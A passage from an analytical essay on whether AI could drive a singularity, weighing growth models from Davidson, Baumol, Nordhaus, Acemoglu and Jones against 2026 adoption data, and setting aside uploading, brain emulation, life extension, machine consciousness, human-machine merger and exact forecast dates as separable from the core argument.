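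Physical limits constrain how long explosive growth could last more than whether it could start. The Earth receives roughly 10,000 times as much energy in sunlight as humanity uses. If energy use rose by 30 per cent a year, it would take about 35 years to reach that level, and the economy would be unrecognisable long before then. Regulation is a more serious obstacle. A law that requires a doctor to approve every prescription keeps a person in the process however good the software is. Countries that allow more automation would grow faster and put pressure on the rest, but not every country has built nuclear power stations despite similar pressure.

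### Loops that run through chips and money

Output can also feed back into AI long before machines do every job. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. In the technological loop, progress in one field, such as chip design, makes research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computing power. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

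A research loop that would slow down on fixed hardware can therefore accelerate once its revenue buys more chips. Suppose the research loop alone has a strength of 0.6, where 1 is the threshold for acceleration, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises revenue by 0.2 per cent. Spending that revenue on training compute and data might add 0.2, and spending it on experiments and AI researchers another 0.1, for a total of 0.9. If the same gain in capability raised revenue by 0.4 per cent, both additions would double and the total would be 1.2.

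In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues use this framework to calculate that AI would need to do only 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector to make growth explosive. Automating 8 per cent would double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in final goods production, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly for chips than elsewhere. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

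The 13 per cent figure assumes that AI's tasks can substitute for human ones fairly easily, so work that only people can do never caps output. Davidson and colleagues consider such caps important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to show it. One of them, Anton Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute, though he did this work at the University of Virginia.

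80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that these wider loops may take five to 20 years, compared with a few months for an explosion in algorithms.

If AI research still needs ever more chips, AI's failure to transform the economy would eventually slow the research too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Five more years of growth at that rate would bring their spending to over $12 trillion a year, about a tenth of today's world output. Investors won't finance that unless AI is earning enormous sums by then.

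### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep getting more expensive. His example was a Beethoven string quartet, which takes four players about as long to perform today as it did in 1800. Factories became far more productive and could pay higher wages, so orchestras, schools and hospitals had to raise wages too, without producing much more per worker. As a result, a growing share of spending goes to the activities whose productivity improves least.

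Imagine an economy of 100 workers, with 50 making goods and 50 caring for people, where everyone wants goods and care in equal amounts. If factories become ten times as productive, workers move into care until the amounts match again, which leaves 9 in factories and 91 in care. Output of both rises by 82 per cent, far short of tenfold. Even if factories needed no workers, all 100 would move into care and output would only double. If machines took over nine-tenths of the work in both factories and care, all 100 workers could do the remaining work, which 10 had done before, and output would rise tenfold.

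Under these assumptions, growth depends on how quickly the share of tasks that people do shrinks. For output to grow by 30 per cent a year, that share has to shrink by about 23 per cent every year. Machines would have to take over half of all work within three years and nine-tenths within nine. Explosive growth is still possible in a Baumol economy, but only if machines rapidly take over one kind of work after another, including the kinds that turn out to be hardest to automate.

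### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (circulated in 2015 and published in a journal in 2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive economic growth. In his model, growth explodes if computers and software can easily replace other inputs. Several changes should appear in the data well before that happens. As computing gets cheaper, businesses should buy so much more of it that its share of spending rises. Income should shift from workers to the owners of capital, and productivity growth should pick up.

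Most of his tests came out negative. Productivity growth, for instance, was not accelerating. Two trends did point towards a singularity: capital was taking a larger share of income, and computers and software made up a growing part of the capital stock. Both were so slow that extending them put the singularity about a century away or more.

The spending test is useful because it can be applied before growth rises. Computing became vastly cheaper between 1985 and 2025, yet information technology accounted for only about 3 to 4.5 per cent of American output throughout. If computers had easily replaced everything else, their share should have risen sharply. But these figures describe computers that needed a person to decide what to compute. We can't infer from them how businesses will respond to software that does a whole job, so the tests are good evidence about the past but much weaker evidence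 about AI agents.

### Acemoglu's estimate, two years on

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, made the best-known low estimate of AI's effects that year, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied three numbers:

1. AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy.
2. Within ten years, businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of that work, or 4.6 per cent of the total.
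3. Costs for that work would fall by about 14 per cent.

Multiplying Acemoglu's three inputs gives a gain of 0.66 per cent in total factor productivity over the decade. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that this is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 0.7 points a year after questioning some of Acemoglu's choices of data. The tenfold gap shows how sensitive the method is to its inputs. Doubling all three makes the result eight times as large.

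Acemoglu also argued that AI would struggle with hard tasks, which depend on context and have no clear measure of success. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* illustrates his point with copywriters, who make up about 0.17 per cent of American workers. Health care, by contrast, accounts for about 13 per cent of jobs and 18 per cent of output.

Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from experiments with early chatbots, before AI agents could complete software tasks that take a person many hours. His conclusion has held up better so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But they expected AI to raise productivity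 by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. If they are right, firms will gain about twice as much in three years as Acemoglu predicted for ten.

Acemoglu's method multiplies the cost savings on existing work by that work's share of the economy. This is reasonable for small changes, but the method leaves out machines that build machines and AI that speeds up research. Even if Acemoglu is right about the decade from 2024, he hasn't shown what would happen in an economy where machines do most of the work.

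### Jones on weak links

Charles Jones takes the possibility of explosive growth more seriously than Acemoglu does. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he accepts that growth could accelerate well beyond the 2 per cent a year that income per person in the United States has averaged for 150 years. But he argues that production is like a chain with many links, and that most of the weak links have to be fixed before output can grow explosively. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s and can solve a huge system of equations in an instant. Yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, partly because a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving.

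Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports two of Jones's illustrations. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so even unlimited free software would raise output only modestly. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones takes to be half of all inputs, output would rise by 19 per cent.

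The software example works only for software that does what today's software does. AI that can do an accountant's job competes for the accountant's salary, and wages are a far larger part of the economy than software. The 19 per cent figure also depends on assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.2 and that every displaced worker stays idle. With those assumptions, the substitution formula from the discussion of computing power gives exactly this number. The table shows how much output rises if displaced workers find other work. The figures for that case are upper limits because they assume that the remaining tasks need only labour.

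| Share of work that becomes free | Elasticity 0.2, displaced workers stay idle | Elasticity 0.2, they move to other tasks | Elasticity 0.5, they stay idle | Elasticity 0.5, they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 18 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times | 316 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Few office workers could retrain as nurses or electricians within a year, but many could over twenty years. Jones's 19 per cent is therefore a better guide to the first years after such a change than to its eventual effect.

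Jones and Tonetti then put weak links into a model of the whole economy. They found that automation has mattered mainly because it moves work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If the set of tasks done by machines had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their later growth in total factor productivity. They measured which tasks machines took over, and when, by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic".

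They use the model to simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises slowly and reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but incomes don't become infinite until around 2060. The paper is marked as preliminary, and its forecasts have already changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from it in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

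One of these two scenarios ends in an explosion, even though people often cite weak links as a reason not to expect one. The dispute is mostly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that Jones's fastest scenario, with growth of 13 per cent by 2040, is too slow, and predicts at least 30 per cent by then because automation will come sooner. Past automation can't settle the dispute, because every earlier machine took over particular tasks and engineers had to design another for the next ones. An AI system that could learn new jobs by itself would break that pattern, but AI has not yet broken it across most of the economy.

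### What the economic data show so far

Figures for 2026 show rapid investment in AI and rising use, but small measured effects on output. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

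Software development, where AI is strongest, looks much as Jones would expect. MIT Sloan reported in September that the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang had found increases of up to 180 per cent in coding activity but only 30 per cent in software releases, and downloads didn't rise to match. Something other than writing code, such as testing a product or finding people who want it, now limits how much useful software reaches people.

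American output per hour grew by between 2 and 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in most of the 2010s. AI may have contributed, but a single country's productivity growth often changes this much for other reasons. Building data centres also adds to measured output, whether or not the finished centres make anyone more productive.

Revenue gives the clearest sign of change. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year, and Anthropic's faster than that. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. That is about 0.2 per cent of American output, but five more years of tripling would bring it to nearly $16 trillion, or half of that output. So either revenue growth slows sharply within a few years or AI takes over a very large part of what businesses now pay for. Revenue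 also leaves out much of AI's value to users. In experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people demanded far more money to give up chatbots than the companies earn from them.

These data fit both Acemoglu's low estimate for the years up to 2026 and Jones's account of weak links. They don't contradict Davidson and colleagues, whose results describe what happens after AI takes over a given share of the work in every sector. Nobody has shown that AI has reached 13 per cent of tasks in farming, medicine or construction.

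### Why slow growth proves little yet

Economic growth can stay at ordinary rates through most of the transition to full automation. The table shows this for the Baumol economy described earlier, in which people want everything in fixed proportions. Every five years, machines take over another 10 per cent of the original work and do it at no cost, while nothing else improves.

| Year | Share of work machines do | Output relative to the start | Yearly growth over the last five years |
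|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1.1 times | 2.1% |
| 15 | 30% | 1.4 times | 2.7% |
| 25 | 50% | 2 times | 3.7% |
| 35 | 70% | 3.3 times | 5.9% |
| 45 | 90% | 10 times | 15% |

In the five years after that, machines take over the last tenth and output has no limit. Automation runs at the same pace throughout, but growth in year 25 would not look extraordinary. Faster automation would shorten the whole path without changing its shape.

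Growth of 2 or 3 per cent in 2026 is therefore almost as likely if explosive growth begins in 2035 as if it never comes, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of whether it will. It does count against forecasts that AI would already have raised growth sharply. Someone could use this argument to explain away slow growth for ever, so anyone who relies on it should say in advance what would change their mind.

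It would be strong evidence against the premise if output per person grew by only a few per cent a year for a decade in a large industry where cheap AI was able and legally allowed to do nearly all the work. It would also count against the premise if the human share of office work fell to, say, 40 per cent and then stopped falling while AI models kept improving.

Evidence for the premise could appear before national growth rises. Businesses would spend a growing share of their budgets on AI even as the price of a given task fell, the opposite of what happened with computers. Wages would fall as a share of income. The human share of the work would shrink by about a quarter every year, in hospitals and on building sites as well as in software companies.

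The most direct measurement would be how long factories with almost no human workers take to produce the equipment for an equal number of new factories, including their chips and power supply. To grow by 30 per cent a year, production must double about every two years and eight months. If automated factories took fifteen years to double in number, the growth in production from them could be less than 5 per cent a year, even if a superintelligence ran every one.

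## Mind uploading, life extension and other claims the case can do without

The six premises of a full singularity forecast don't require anyone to live forever, copy a mind into a computer or merge with a machine. Many people still first hear of the singularity through these ideas, largely because Kurzweil promises all of them together in his books. We can test how much each idea matters to the forecast by removing it, as with the six premises.

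### Uploading as a way to survive

Uploading means moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Chalmers discusses it in the second half of his paper, after arguing for superintelligence. In the version many people expect to come first, technicians would freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer model. He asks whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

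Some philosophers hold that only living tissue can be conscious, and others that any system organised in the right way can be. Chalmers takes the second view. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond exactly as the originals did. Her behaviour never changes, so if she lost consciousness, it would have to vanish suddenly at some point or fade while she went on saying that everything looked normal. He finds it more plausible that she would stay conscious. Whether an upload would be the same person is a harder question. If a scan left the original brain unharmed, the original person would still be there after the upload started running, so it would be odd to say that she had moved into the computer.

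If Chalmers is wrong, and no upload is conscious and nobody survives the process, people who hoped to escape death this way would lose a great deal. But an AI system doesn't need to be conscious, or to have once been a person, to find faster training code. The two subjects are separate enough that Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, could reprint his pages on uploading without the argument for superintelligence. Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, disputed his claims in the same book. Even if Pigliucci is right on every point about uploading, Good's argument is unaffected.

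### Emulation as a route to human-level AI

The technology behind uploading has a second role, which does affect the forecast. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a brain emulation only if it reproduces the internal processes that cause a brain's behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

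Chalmers uses emulation to argue that human-level AI is coming:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So there will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers supports the first step by noting that every other organ seems to work by physical laws. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that human thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that engineers could then build machines that use those processes. He concedes that human-level AI might be impossible if something non-physical controls our behaviour, but he sees little evidence of this.

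The argument from brain emulation gives some support to Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI, but it can't take his case any further by itself. A more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, so emulation isn't what Chalmers calls an extendible method. Emulated researchers would have to find another way to build a more intelligent system, although they might find it sooner if they ran on fast hardware or worked in large groups.

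Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has captured every signal from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that the simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

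Fruit flies are a more realistic target. Also in 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model from the wiring of a fly's 140,000 neurons and reproduced parts of its feeding and grooming, though most of the model's neurons were inactive. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, claimed to have connected a full fly emulation to a simulated body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the new part. That September, demonstrations of virtual flies playing video games spread on social media. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of one demonstration had admitted that it worked on only one piece of music.

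Schons thinks human brain emulation is likely within the next few decades. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes an older estimate from Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). According to Sandberg's model, if emulation ever arrives, it has a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2059 and is very unlikely to arrive before 2030.

Language models have made mind uploading largely unnecessary to the case for a singularity. When Chalmers wrote, no program came near general human ability, so the prospect of copying a brain was valuable evidence that human-level AI was possible. Developers have since built AI systems without copying a brain, and we can test how much research those systems do. Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or muscles.

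The emulation argument still helps if language models stall, for example by never learning to choose good research questions. A faithful emulation of a good researcher would have the original's judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that emulation faces different technical bottlenecks, so trouble in machine learning need not hold it up. But the emulation would have to learn as a brain does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, warns that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories, which would make it a poor scientist. Emulation is also probably decades away, so it can't support a forecast of an intelligence explosion by 2030.

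### Emulated workers in The Age of Em

Emulation matters much more to Robin Hanson's forecast. In *The Age of Em*, he imagines companies that scan human brains and run the scans as workers, called "ems". A company trains one em for a job and then copies it a million times. Once ems are cheap, perhaps within a century, they replace people in most jobs. Hanson thinks the world economy might then double every few weeks, the pace he had already projected from his history of growth modes.

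Ems can speed up growth without being cleverer than people because, as with any machine that replaces labour, extra output pays for extra workers. In an exchange reproduced in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, Hanson expects ems to make their brains smarter eventually, but isn't sure "that will make much difference". His prediction of a transformed economy therefore doesn't rely on superintelligence.

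If emulation turns out to be impossible, the world Hanson describes won't exist, because he derives its details from workers with human minds. But the growth argument requires only workers that companies can copy cheaply and that can do nearly every job. Ordinary AI would work equally well if it met both conditions.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson doubted that ordinary software would soon match brains at what they do best, because brains are so well integrated that matching them would take unrealistically large investments. He argued that brain emulations, or ems, could run on the same fast hardware as other software and so could win back jobs that people had lost to computers. In his book he had estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that it would be a useful guide to the future, but here he put the chance at 80 per cent. *Researcher Returns Diminish* answers readers who objected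 that ordinary AI would follow within hours of the first ems. Hanson was writing before today's language models, and it now looks more likely that AI will come first.

Cost is another problem for ems. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at $40,000 an hour. If it ran five times as fast as a person, the work a person does in an hour would still cost $8,000, or 40 times the pay of a senior professional. The author worked out these rough figures with help from an AI model, and they assume a detailed simulation of every neuron. If the price of computing halved every two years, the gap with human pay would close in about eleven years. By then ems would also have to compete with AI, which the author expects to be far cheaper.

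Some criticisms of Hanson's book apply only to ems, while others apply to any copied worker. Writing for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind". Whether ems are conscious matters a great deal to someone thinking of becoming one, but an employer gets the same work either way. In another Econlib post, Caplan objected that bottlenecks would prevent the world economy from ever doubling in a year. That objection applies equally to growth driven by language models. A reader replied that monthly doubling was reasonable because an em needs only hardware, electricity and a building with a network connection. But the factories and power stations that supply the hardware and electricity currently take years to build.

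### Longevity escape velocity

"Longevity escape velocity" is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey helped popularise the idea in the 2000s. He regards ageing as a build-up of damage that doctors could repair from time to time. The first treatments might give a 60-year-old another thirty years, leaving time to develop better treatments for the damage the first ones missed.

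In Xataka On's *Humans Are Living Longer and Longer*, Kurzweil says that research now adds about four months to people's life expectancy each year, and that by 2029 it will add a full year. The table shows how different rates would affect someone who would otherwise expect to live another 30 years.

| Life expectancy regained each year | Years until none is left |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 4 months | 45 |
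| 9 months | 120 |
| 11 months | 360 |
| 12 months or more | Never runs out |

Even in the last row, people would still die in accidents. The average also doesn't show who benefits. Much of the past rise in life expectancy came from saving children's lives, which doesn't help someone who is already 70.

Kurzweil's dates for life extension have slipped. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes his 2009 claim that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which doesn't seem to have happened. By June 2026 he was predicting longevity escape velocity for 2032, according to Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026).

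He expects AI to make life extension possible, in combination with what Ynetnews describes as computational medicine and molecular biology. He therefore predicts life extension from progress in AI, and that progress doesn't depend on life extension. Ageing might prove too complicated to repair, or it might take decades of trials to show that a treatment lengthens lives. Neither would stop AI from improving the next AI model. A breakthrough wouldn't be evidence for the AI premises either, since biologists might find one without machines that can do AI research.

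Medicine could eventually provide evidence about one premise, that AI capability leads to change outside the computer. Nobody can test this yet, but if AI far better than any biologist worked on ageing for twenty years and achieved nothing, that would be a reason to expect slow progress in other physical fields too.

### Conscious machines

Chalmers's argument for superintelligence does not require machines to be conscious, although popular accounts often describe the singularity as the moment when machines "wake up". He measures intelligence by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that a machine could behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but points out that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had experiences.

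Consciousness matters to the forecast only if doing AI research requires some ability that depends on being conscious, and machines can never be conscious. Machines would then keep failing at particular tasks, and researchers could discover this by testing them, without settling what consciousness is.

Consciousness matters far more to whether the result would be good than to how much growth it would produce. A million copied workers who can suffer would raise a moral problem that a million unfeeling programs would not, even if both produced the same growth.

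### Merging with machines

Kurzweil includes human–machine merger in the meaning of "singularity". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the singularity as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology. He expects the intelligence of people joined to their machines to multiply a billionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his promise that people will then be funnier, sexier and better at music.

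Kurzweil's singularity requires people to merge with machines, so superintelligent machines alone would not bring it about. Good's intelligence explosion needs no human participants once it has started. Without a merger, Vinge would lose one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, the one that links people closely to computers. Chalmers suspects that enhanced brains would be at best the first stage of an explosion, because living tissue limits how fast they can work. He also lists merger as one of four possible outcomes for people afterwards, along with extinction, isolation and inferiority.

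Two people can disagree about "the singularity" without contradicting each other. A neuroscientist who showed that brain implants will never carry enough information would refute a large part of Kurzweil's vision, but not the claim that AI systems will speed up AI research. Likewise, an implant that lets a paralysed person type is no evidence that returns to AI research are high.

### Exact dates

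The case for a singularity doesn't depend on exact dates, though they attract the most attention and are the easiest claims to check. Chalmers considers the precise values "not too important" to his argument. Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 have both passed, but that doesn't weaken the logic of their reasoning about machines that design machines.

A missed date should still lower confidence somewhat that superintelligence will ever arrive, though it is far from refuting the claim. Suppose someone in 2000 put the chance of it ever arriving at 80 per cent, with half of that chance falling before 2025. When 2025 passes without it, the original estimate leaves 40 per cent for a later arrival and 20 per cent for none. The chance that it ever arrives should therefore fall from 80 per cent to 40 out of 60, or about 67 per cent.

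Dates matter more to Kurzweil's case, because his school's strong claim is that smooth trends let forecasters date the arrival of AI. If 2029 passes without an AI that meets his standard, that will count against the method but hardly at all against Good's argument. If such an AI does arrive in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for the date, but its arrival won't show that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

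A forecast with no date can never be shown wrong unless it has some other test, such as a measured return to research or the human share of work in hospitals. A forecaster's reputation is a poor substitute for such a test. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* introduces Kurzweil as the technologist who predicted the spread of the internet decades early. This is some evidence that he is good at extending trends in computing, but much weaker evidence about ageing. It is almost no evidence about whether AI can overcome diminishing returns in its own research, because the internet spread without machines doing any research.
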